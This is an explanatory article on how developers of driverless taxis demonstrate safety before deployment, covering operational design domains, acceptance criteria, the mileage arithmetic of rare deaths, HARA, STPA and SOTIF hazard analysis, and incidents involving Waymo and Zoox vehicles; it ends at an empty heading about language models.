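# How self-driving vehicles are shown to be safe before deployment: hazard analysis, scenario testing and the evidence on crashes

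## What has to be shown, and why test miles alone cannot show it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is on. Several companies now run such systems on public roads with nobody at the wheel, mostly as taxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, served the public in ten US cities by early 2026 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for these systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

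Before a company takes the human out of the driver's seat, it has to show that the system is safe enough. Industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity; *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions for Waymo. So a developer has to establish how much risk remains and argue that society can accept it. Driving test vehicles for a long time and counting the crashes can measure the risk of minor crashes, but deaths are too rare per mile for a test fleet to measure their rate this way before deployment.

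### From sensor data to a planned path

A driverless taxi carries cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and Waymo's taxis also carry inertial sensors and microphones (Waymo, 2020). Many times a second, software turns the sensor readings into movement. Perception first converts the raw data into detections, a list of objects with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction then gives each object one or more paths it may take over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed that keep the taxi clear of those objects and within the traffic rules, and a control program converts the plan into steering and braking. An error in one step can affect every later step. If perception misses a pedestrian, prediction gives that pedestrian no path, and the taxi does not plan to brake for them.

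Some newer designs train a single neural network to do most of this. Liu and colleagues describe such "end-to-end" systems as black boxes whose failures are hard to foresee and can occur in routine driving.

The engineering association SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels by the role left to the human. At Levels 0 to 2, a person is still the driver and has to watch the road, even when the car handles both steering and speed. A Level 3 system does the driving but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system is designed to drive and handle its own failures, for instance by pulling over, without relying on a human to step in. A Level 5 system does the same without Level 4's limits on where and when it can drive. Waymo's remote staff can give a Level 4 car information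 and direction, but the automated driving system still does all the driving.

The levels in J3016 describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how well either performs them. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, "Level 4" means that the system does not rely on a person to catch its mistakes, but this is not evidence that the system is safe.

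A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for. One service's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city, up to 45 mph, without snow. Any claim that the system is safe applies only to that domain, and evidence of safety on dry streets does little to show that the system is safe on icy ones.

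### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling down a city street at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). A child steps into its path from behind a van parked at the kerb and becomes visible 12 metres ahead.

At a steady speed the taxi covers those 12 metres in 0.9 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 8 metres per second every second, so the taxi needs 11.2 metres to stop. To avoid the child, it would have to brake fully within about six hundredths of a second, which is not realistic. With a delay of half a second, it hits the child at about 22 mph. If it had slowed to 23 mph before reaching the van, the same braking after the same delay would have stopped it just short of the child. Fast detection of a half-hidden child matters a good deal here, and so does planning to slow down before any child can be detected.

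Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo vehicle hit the child. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. It also said, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. These speeds are the company's own figures, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If the figures are right, the car's modest approach speed probably did much to limit the harm.

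### Faults, and systems that are not good enough

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person. The same hazard can arise whether the car is broken or working as its makers intended.

Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, deals with faults in hardware and software, such as a corroded connector that cuts off the radar. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, deals with harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a low sun can wash out the picture from a taxi's working camera, so that the taxi fails to detect a child by a van. Engineers call the low sun a triggering condition. The two kinds of problem need different remedies. A spare camera helps if the first one fails, but an identical spare facing the same sun produces the same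 useless picture.

A taxi that detects everything correctly and still passes the van too fast is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues argue that neither standard deals with how a vehicle reacts to and interacts with traffic, and they propose "behavioral safety" as a separate field. This seems partly a dispute about labels, since they also report that Aurora, another developer, bases its behavioural safety work on SOTIF and functional safety. Their practical point, that someone has to test the vehicle's decisions, holds under either label. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test programme made up of unusual events would miss many of the situations that lead to crashes.

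Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken all its safety measures. An acceptance criterion is the limit on how much of that risk is tolerable. A validation target is the amount of evidence, in miles or test cases, that would show the system meets the criterion. A simple criterion might be that the system causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The next step is to work out how many miles it would take to show this.

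### The arithmetic of rare deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated the answer in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, using the US rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That figure is still usable, since NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives 1.10 for 2025.

Start with the best case, in which the test fleet has no fatal crash at all. Call the rate of fatal crashes per mile r, and suppose that every mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far that a system with a rate of exactly r would have had only a 5% chance of so clean a record:

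e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

If r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The RAND rate counts deaths, and some crashes kill more than one person, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer and the required mileage is slightly higher. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, n falls to about 64 million miles, but a system right at the limit would pass half the time.

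Even 275 million miles is an optimistic figure, because it assumes no deaths, and a good system may well have at least one. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A system twice as safe would average one and a half, and would still have a 78% chance of at least one. To have an 80% chance of causing none, it would need to be about thirteen times as safe as human drivers.

A test can continue after a death, but it then requires more miles. Kalra and Paddock give a general formula for tests with failures. For the same rate and 95% confidence, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, two deaths to 578 million and three to 711 million.

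All of this shows only that the system is no worse than human drivers. Suppose it is really 20% better, and the developer wants to prove that it is better at all. If h is the human rate and s the system's true rate, the miles needed are

n = s × (z / (h − s))²

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. For a 20% improvement n is about 5 billion miles, and even then the test has only an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes z to 2.487 and the distance to more than 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the hundred cars. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion. There is also a grim side to the 11 billion. A system 20% better than human drivers would be involved in about 99 deaths on the way, in a test meant to come before release.

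Kalra and Paddock ran the same sums for injuries and for crashes of all kinds, which are far more common:

| What the test miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
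| Rate lower than the human one, if truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can drive enough miles to measure its injury and crash rates. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle). But it drove those miles after release, and a low injury rate does not by itself establish a low death rate.

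The fatality rate for human drivers is itself uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treated it as exactly known, and said that this made their results optimistic. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and NHTSA's figures show a drop of almost 8% between 2024 and 2025, from 1.19 to 1.10. It is also a national average that includes motorcycles and rural highways, so it is a poor match for a city taxi. However, a society willing to accept a system at most slightly worse than human drivers could use a different test, which might require fewer miles.

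### What a software update does to old miles

The calculation assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles, but every developer changes its system over time. Waymo decides on readiness for a specific configuration of the ADS in a specific deployment, and each new release is statistically a somewhat different system with its own unknown r. The hundred-car fleet covers about 22 million miles a year, so with a new release every month, each version would drive less than 2 million miles.

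How much the miles driven before a software update still count as evidence depends on what the update changed. If it affects only the screen in the back seat, nearly all the earlier evidence still applies. If engineers retrain the perception network, detections may change anywhere, including those of children half hidden by vans, and the earlier record counts only as far as the engineers can show that the new version is no worse. Kalra and Paddock warn that showing this by driving takes many millions of miles again.

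After a fatal crash, a company will repair the cause and may then restart its count of test miles from zero. A later run without a fatal crash is a fair zero-failure test only if the repair really changed the system. A company that restarts its count after every fatal crash will eventually get a long run without one by luck.

Road testing is still useful because it turns up situations that nobody had thought of and measures frequent events, such as hard braking, quite well. But most of the evidence about deaths has to come from analysis and from tests aimed at dangerous situations, including simulations that make rare events common and then adjust the results for how rare those events really are. Kalra and Paddock doubted that even these methods could establish safety before release.

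### The tasks in order

The new UN rules call for a similar mix. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for one of them, which would require a safety management system, simulation, track and real-road tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment. In practice, teams go back and forth between the tasks, but each task depends on the one before.

1. Set the operating conditions and the safety target. This gives the hazard analysts an ODD and a set of acceptance criteria.
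2. Analyse the hazards. The resulting list of dangerous behaviours and triggering conditions fixes what perception and planning have to cope with.
3. Test perception. The planning engineers need its error rates, for example how late it detects a half-hidden child.
4. Test planning, given those errors. Its weak points, such as the speed past a parked van, go into the scenarios.
5. Build a set of scenarios, each a described stretch of traffic that serves as a test. Their variations are the ground for the next search.
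6. Search for rare failures and estimate how often they occur. Most of this happens in simulation, so the estimate is provisional.
7. Check the simulator against tracks and roads, which tells the people deciding on release how far to trust the estimate.
8. Test on the road and decide whether to release. The results and the reasons for the decision go into the safety case.
9. Write the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and have others judge it. It commits the developer to a prediction.
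10. Compare that prediction with real crashes, and take whatever it got wrong back to the hazard analysis.

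## Setting the operating conditions and the safety target

Before anyone analyses hazards, the developer has to write down where and when the taxi will drive and how much risk is acceptable there. The developer specifies the roads first because the usual benchmark for risk is the human crash rate, which differs between a 25 mph street and a 55 mph highway.

### Writing down the operating domain

ISO (2023), the international standards body, provides a common checklist for this in its standard 34503. It has three parts: scenery (everything fixed, from junctions to the road surface), environmental conditions (weather, particulates, light and data connection) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The developer works down the list and sets a permitted range for each attribute. Part of the taxi's domain might look like this, with invented values:

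| Category | Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Mapped streets of one city |
| Scenery | Speed limit | Up to 45 mph |
| Scenery | Surface | Paved, free of snow and ice |
| Environment | Rainfall | Up to 7.6 mm per hour |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, or night with street lamps |
| Dynamic | Road users | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians of any age |

The limits need to be measurable, such as 7.6 mm of rain per hour rather than "light rain", which two engineers could interpret differently. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, went further and wrote an ISO 34503 domain in a configuration language that software can check. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and fills in 2.7 if the engineer enters nothing. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives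 on, so the engineer has to specify it.

Someone also has to decide how to treat unlisted conditions. Skoglund and colleagues explain that a restrictive definition includes only the conditions it names, while a permissive one includes everything it does not exclude. If nobody thought to list heavy smoke, a restrictive definition places it outside the domain, and the taxi should not drive in it. With a permissive definition, the developer has unknowingly promised that the taxi can cope with heavy smoke. The restrictive form seems the better default for a car with no driver.

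### Noticing the edge of the domain

Rain in a city can exceed the limit the developer set for the vehicle. ISO therefore distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed, and the current operational domain, which is the conditions around it right now. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) expresses this in terms of sets. If D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ are the sets of possible values for each attribute, an operational domain is the set of all their combinations, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. The ODD is the permitted part of that set, and the vehicle has to keep checking whether its current combination lies inside it.

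In the EU this is a legal duty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, requires the system to recognise the limits of its domain, respond when a condition no longer holds and anticipate exits. At the boundary the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in a safe condition. Under the 2022 text, braking in this manoeuvre is meant to stay at or below 4 metres per second squared, except after severe failures. Stopping from 30 mph at that rate takes about 22 metres, twice the distance of the hard stop for the child. Rain usually builds slowly enough to allow such a stop, but if a bank of smoke came into view 15 metres ahead, the vehicle would enter it before stopping.

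On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software could fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and Zoox recalled it on all 105 vehicles. Listing smoke as an excluded condition would not have helped, because the car could not recognise it. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring, so a domain can follow the standard and still contain limits the vehicle cannot check. A sensible developer adds a column to the table, naming the sensor or data feed that measures each attribute.

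### What a narrow domain saves

A narrower domain leaves less to test. If engineers distinguish five levels of rain, four of light, six speed limits and eight road layouts, they have 960 combinations. With two levels of rain, three of light, three speed limits and five layouts, they have 90. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' lobby group, agrees that a loosely defined domain adds to the work of validation. Lower speeds also make the driving easier. Reducing the speed cap from 45 mph to 30 shortens a hard stop from about 25 metres to 11, so the perception system does not have to detect a child from as far away.

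Tight operating limits also have drawbacks. A self-driving taxi reaches them more often, and each time it may have to stop in traffic. Human crash data for a few streets in fair weather are sparse, which makes the benchmark less certain. Developers also cannot sensibly exclude some hazards. Even if a taxi avoids the streets around a school, it will still encounter children elsewhere.

### Candidate acceptance criteria

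The broadest criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable to society in the given context. It is part of the legal definition of vehicle safety in the US. Its main strength is that it allows for some remaining risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that rules aimed at zero risk could keep the technology off the road altogether, and that very cautious driving sacrifices mobility. But the criterion sets no numerical limit, so in practice it serves as a top-level goal with more specific criteria beneath it.

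One possible safety target is that the system should cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Anyone with crash counts and mileage can check whether a system meets this target, and it relates directly to the number of people hurt. Its weakness is the comparison group, which includes drivers who are drunk, sleepy or texting.

The new UN rules adopt the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", which excludes careless or incompetent drivers from the comparison with human drivers. Unlike a crash rate, this standard can also be used to judge a single event. For example, an assessor can ask whether a careful driver would have passed a parked van at 30 mph.

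Under the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a developer must keep adding safety measures until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Slowing from 30 to 23 mph beside the van delays the passengers by about a second, so the taxi should do it even if its crash record is already better than that of human drivers. Unlike the other criteria, this one does not allow a developer to stop once it has passed a set threshold. However, it depends on judgements about burden, and without a separate upper limit on risk, a developer could use it to justify a high risk that is expensive to reduce.

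Regulators can combine different safety benchmarks. The European Commission's 2022 text treats risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. For setting the criteria, it directs manufacturers to accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the art, which could easily lead to three different safety targets.

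### A criterion is not a validation target

Older car standards did not require developers to state an acceptable level of risk. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers using ISO 26262 classify a hazardous event by its severity, its exposure (how often the situation arises) and its controllability, then apply the measures prescribed for that class. The standard does not specify how much risk should remain. This was workable while a human driver could overrule the system. ISO 21448, by contrast, requires developers to define acceptance criteria.

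It also separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target, according to the definitions quoted by Favarò and colleagues. If the acceptance criterion is at most one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, the validation target at 95% confidence is 4.5 million test miles without an injury crash. A developer who accepts 50% confidence needs only about a million such miles, but the tolerable risk is the same. This separation makes it harder to relax the safety goal unnoticed when the test budget runs out.

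### From human crashes to miles per event

Zoox published how it sets its safety target in August 2026. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, a reprint of the company's own article, Zoox starts from federal data on human drivers' crashes and mileage, including NHTSA's sample of crashes and its records of fatal ones. It separates the data by road speed, weights them to match the roads in its operating domain, and checks the result against its test fleet's miles and events. It does this for collisions, injuries and deaths, counting harm to anyone involved, inside or outside the robotaxi.

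The same method works for the example taxi. The human rates below are invented, in events per million miles:

| Speed limit | Share of taxi's miles | Collisions | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 mph | 50% | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.004 |
| 30–35 mph | 35% | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.010 |
| 40–45 mph | 15% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.020 |
| Human benchmark for this mix | 100% | 5.35 | 1.33 | 0.0085 |
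| Target: miles per event at half the human rate | | 374,000 | 1.5 million | 235 million |

If wᵢ is the share of miles on roads of type i, rᵢ the human rate there and k the chosen improvement factor, then

human benchmark R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

target in miles per event = k / R

For fatal crashes, R is 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.35 × 0.010 + 0.15 × 0.020 = 0.0085 per million miles, or one per 118 million miles. With k = 2, the target is one per 235 million miles. Averaging the miles per fatal crash on the three road types, instead of the crash rates, would give one per 168 million miles for human drivers and make them look much safer than they are.

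The target depends heavily on the mix of roads. If the taxi moves onto faster roads, so that the shares become 35%, 25% and 40%, the target loosens to one fatal crash per 168 million miles. This is fair because human drivers in this example also have more fatal crashes on those roads, but the company has to recalculate its benchmark with every expansion. Analysts also have to correct the human rates for unreported crashes, which distort them.

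By the rule of three from the zero-failure test, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets these targets would take 1.1 million miles without a collision, 4.5 million without an injury crash or 705 million without a fatal one. Zoox had driven about three million autonomous miles by August 2026. That mileage could be enough to show that a fleet meets a collision target like this one, but not the injury or fatality targets.

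The improvement factor has to be chosen, because no calculation gives it. It makes sense to set it above one, because the benchmark and the prediction may both be wrong and the public seems to expect more of machines. In a December 2024 survey by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, 68% of adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars (Consumer Reports, 2026). In the example, a factor of 1.1 would allow one fatal crash per 129 million miles, and a factor of 5 would allow one per 588 million.

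Zoox describes its target as "significantly safer" than human drivers. *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the company does not define "significantly" or give the figure its fleet has reached. Waymo does not publish its numerical targets either. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out twelve acceptance criteria based on Waymo's practice but left out the numbers, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. That is a better reason to delay an industry-wide threshold than for a company to withhold its own targets. Outsiders can examine the method, but they need those targets to judge how demanding it is.

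### What an average can hide

Suppose human driving in the taxi's domain causes 0.85 deaths per 100 million miles, 0.50 among people in vehicles and 0.35 among pedestrians and cyclists. A driverless fleet cuts deaths in vehicles to 0.05, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise to 0.375. The total is 0.425, half the human rate, so the fleet meets its target even though it kills 7% more pedestrians and cyclists per mile. The EU's 2022 rules forbid ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those inside, but a single total for deaths would hide this increase. Separate targets for each group would reveal it, but each target would be based on fewer deaths and so take more miles to confirm.

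A car can also meet an average safety target while making errors no careful driver would make. A self-driving taxi never drinks or looks at a phone, so it avoids many of the crashes human drivers have. It could still do better than the human average if it passed every parked van at 30 mph, or very occasionally drove into someone standing in plain view. Philip Koopman and William Widen, whose work Nolte and colleagues review, argue that safety has to mean more than a reduction in net harm. Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough to cover this. On either view, the developer needs some criterion besides total harm.

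Waymo uses criteria based on both averages and individual events, and Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues call choosing between the two a "false choice". Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with that of human drivers at each level of severity. Its criteria also cover compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and collision avoidance in set scenarios, judged against a model of a good driver. Zoox accepts that its overall rate does not sufficiently cover rare situations, and has a separate set of simulated tests in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver.

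This answers much of the objection, but results are still averaged within groups of scenarios. In Waymo's collision avoidance criterion, each scenario counts for or against the system, but the pass mark applies to the whole group, so a good result with cyclists at junctions could offset a poor one elsewhere in the same group. Reviewers can catch this by examining serious events one at a time, which other Waymo criteria provide for. The companies also differ on how fully risk can be quantified. Zoox adds the risks from software, vehicle and operations into one estimate, while Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues hold that a complete numerical total is not yet achievable, which leaves more to the judgement of the people who approve a release.

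### Measuring a careful driver

Judging single events against a careful driver requires some way to establish what that driver would have done. In February 2026 comments to NHTSA on the draft UN rules, Consumer Reports accepted the human comparison as a general concept but called it insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers could certify against and the regulator could check. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made nearly the same complaint on the same day, noting that the draft neither defined the human baseline nor specified how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of manufacturers' claims, while the Alliance warns against writing the standard into law before researchers can measure it.

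A proposed revision of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the UN rules, would let manufacturers choose how to determine and apply the concept and have them explain their method. It would not favour any approach in advance. Assessors could question the explanation, but two companies could still meet the same standard while assuming quite different drivers.

For a single situation, a developer can turn the standard into a testable rule. If a child might appear 12 metres ahead as the taxi passes the parked van, the taxi must be slow enough to stop within that distance, which means a speed of about 23 mph or less. But the 12 metres is a judgement, and a driver who assumed 8 metres would have to slow to about 18 mph.

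## Hazard analysis: listing what can go wrong and why

Once the operating domain and acceptance criteria are written down, analysts list the ways the taxi could hurt someone in that domain and the causes of each. Developers usually combine several methods, because a broken part, a badly timed command and glare from a low sun are different kinds of cause, and analysts using a method designed to find one kind tend to miss the others.

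### Rating malfunctions under ISO 26262

The functional safety standard begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts take a function such as braking and list how it could malfunction: the taxi might not brake, might brake too weakly, or might brake when the road is clear. They pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the pair for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how common the driving situation is, not how often the part fails. E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates whether the people involved could still prevent the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of them could prevent it.

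Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but if none of the ratings is zero, adding up the digits gives the same answer: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Some plausible ratings for the taxi:

| Malfunction | Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
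|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | City street with people near the kerb | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Full braking for no reason | City street with a car close behind | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Moving off after a collision | Person lying against or under the taxi | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

The analysts turn the top row into a safety goal, rated ASIL D, that the taxi must not fail to brake for a person in its path. The level determines how rigorous the design, testing and backup hardware must be. For ASIL D, the standard's usual target is fewer than one random hardware failure that violates the goal per 100 million hours. At 25 mph, that is fewer than one per 2.5 billion miles, while the example taxi's target was one fatal crash per 235 million miles. If the engineers meet the hardware target, most of the remaining deaths should have causes other than random hardware failure.

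Controllability has to be assessed differently when a car has no driver. In an ordinary car, it mostly measures whether the driver can brake or steer to avoid harm. The definition covers anyone involved, so in a driverless taxi it depends on whether a child in its path can jump back or the driver behind can stop. A careful analyst doesn't count on the child reacting, and remote staff can't intervene in the less than a second before the taxi reaches the child. Most serious hazards therefore get C3, so controllability, one of the rating's three factors, does little to distinguish between them. A malfunction rated S3, E4 and C1 in a car with a driver is ASIL B, but in the taxi it becomes ASIL D because C1 rises to C3.

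Exposure is easier to manipulate, because an analyst can lower it by describing a situation more narrowly. "A street with people near the kerb" is E4, but "a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk in the rain" might be E1. Using the second description would lower the level for failed brakes from D to A, although the street is the same. The standard forbids dividing situations so finely that the level falls inappropriately, and reviewers should check for this.

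### Tracing unsafe commands with STPA

When a taxi brakes late because of a low sun, there is no malfunction to rate. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands in a system instead of its faults. It assumes that parts can cause an accident by interacting badly even when none has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four steps from the method's handbook.

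The analysts start by listing losses and hazards. For the taxi, one loss is a person's death or injury. Two hazards that can lead to it are that the taxi comes too close to a person, and that the taxi moves while a person is touching it or underneath it. The handbook defines a hazard as a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, so an analyst cannot drop one because it is unlikely.

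They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. Remote staff advise the driving software, which commands the brakes, steering and motor. Cameras, lidar and wheel sensors send readings back to the software, and the staff receive video. The software bases its commands on an internal model of the street, which can be wrong.

Next, they take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

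| How the command is unsafe | Brake | Pull over after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The taxi does not brake when the child steps out | The taxi stays in a fast lane although nobody is near it, and another car hits it |
| Given when it should not be | The taxi brakes hard for a shadow with a car close behind | The taxi pulls over with a person underneath it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The taxi starts to brake half a second after the child appears | The taxi pulls over before anyone has established where the injured person is |
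| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The taxi releases the brakes while the child is still in front of it | The taxi keeps heading for the kerb after its wheels meet resistance |

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each entry could come about. Suppose the taxi does not slow for the child. The software may have had the right information but made a bad decision, for instance by predicting that the child would wait at the kerb. The information may have been wrong or missing because the van blocked the lidar. The software may have sent a brake command that never reached the brakes. Or the brakes may have worked while the tyres slid on wet leaves. For the person under the taxi, an obvious scenario is that no sensor covers the space beneath the car, so the software's model of the street does not include them. The analysts can turn this into a requirement that, after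 a collision, the taxi stay still until it or a remote worker has established where everyone involved is.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that an STPA of a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The method does not estimate how likely each one is, so the team needs another way to decide which to tackle first.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, filled in the same four rows for an emergency swerve around a truck blocking a T-junction. One entry was swerving when there is no obstacle, which could cause a rear-end collision. They argue that neither HARA nor STPA describes how a hazard develops into a loss, and they add a diagram of states, from normal driving through an imminent collision to recovery or impact. In their simulations, strategies that included steering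 avoided the collision in 81% of cases. These strategies also cut the mean remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h, a reduction that would not appear in a list recording only whether the taxi hits the child.

### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards caused by the limits of a system that is working as designed. Analysts ask what each sensor and algorithm does poorly, then which conditions inside the operating domain would expose that weakness. The checklist for the domain is a good place to start. Under "light", they would consider low sun. Under "road users", they would consider a crouching child, who may be too low for the detector, and a child in a carnival costume, who may not resemble anything in its training data. Combinations of conditions also matter, because a camera that works in low sun with a clean lens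 may not work with a dirty one. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger opening the door into traffic.

The team then works out what the taxi would do in each condition and whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it is not, they can improve the sensors or software, make the taxi slow down, or exclude the condition from the domain. They also use the triggering conditions to help set the perception requirements and choose test scenarios.

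The standard sorts all situations in the domain into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The taxi passes the van slowly in daylight, and tests confirm that it can stop | Low sun hides the child from the camera, and the team knows it |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the situation, but the taxi would handle it | Nobody has considered the situation, and the taxi would hurt someone |

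Analysis and testing reveal previously unknown situations, and design changes make unsafe situations safe. Heavy smoke may well have been an unknown and unsafe situation for Zoox until the fire scene of June 2026 made it known. New tests are needed to establish whether a software fix has made it safe. Retraining the perception network can also make known situations unknown again.

A developer has to show that the risk from the remaining unsafe situations meets the acceptance criteria, but does not have to eliminate every such situation. Engineers can estimate the risk from known situations by testing them. They can't design specific tests for situations they don't know about, so they have to keep searching for these on the road and in simulation, and judge the risk from what they find.

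### What each method finds and misses

A HARA routinely covers failures such as a processor crash that blocks the brake command, and it also sets how rare such a failure must be. STPA would identify the same failure as a command that never reaches the brakes, but would not give a figure for how rare it must be.

A planner that passes the van at 30 mph because it detects nobody there is working as designed, so a HARA tends to miss it. An analyst using STPA finds it through the "too late" row, if someone asks what the software assumes about the space behind the van. The low sun is harder to find with STPA, because the analyst gets as far as "the information was wrong" but only someone who knows cameras will add the sun as a cause. The SOTIF search includes that person.

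*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares STPA with older techniques, including fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis. Fault trees work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis works forward from the ways each part could fail. The paper rates STPA strong on interactions between parts and on hazards that arise without faults, and these two older techniques weak on both. It also rates STPA's cost as high and theirs as low. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not the result of a trial, although they fit the examples above.

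### When one learned model does the driving

STPA depends on a diagram with several boxes. If a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, the diagram has one large box, and the analysis can't get much more specific than "the model did not brake". A HARA is less affected because it rates what the vehicle does, regardless of what is inside it.

Kou and colleagues extend STPA by analysing perception, navigation, and prediction and planning separately. They also apply the four ways a command can be unsafe to the people and tools that produce the model, across five stages: designing the scenes, preparing the data, training, verification and deployment. A decision about training data then counts as a command that can be missing or wrong.

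They tried this on a Level 3 highway system. Only three of the 14 unsafe control actions they give as examples occur in deployment. The others include training scenes that lack the sharp light contrast at tunnel entrances, training that favours fast cruising over safe merging, and an evaluator that scores emergency manoeuvres too generously. For the taxi, the equivalents would be training data with too few examples of half-hidden children, or labels that mark a child only when the whole body is visible. Such defects are cheaper to fix before training than after a crash.

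The researchers say that conventional STPA would have missed most of these examples. That is plausible, since conventional STPA usually covers only the vehicle in operation, but they did not have a second team apply it to check. Their system also consists of separate modules with defined interfaces, trained together. A fully monolithic network has no such modules, so the analysis inside the model would not apply to it, though the examination of data and training still would.

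### What language models add

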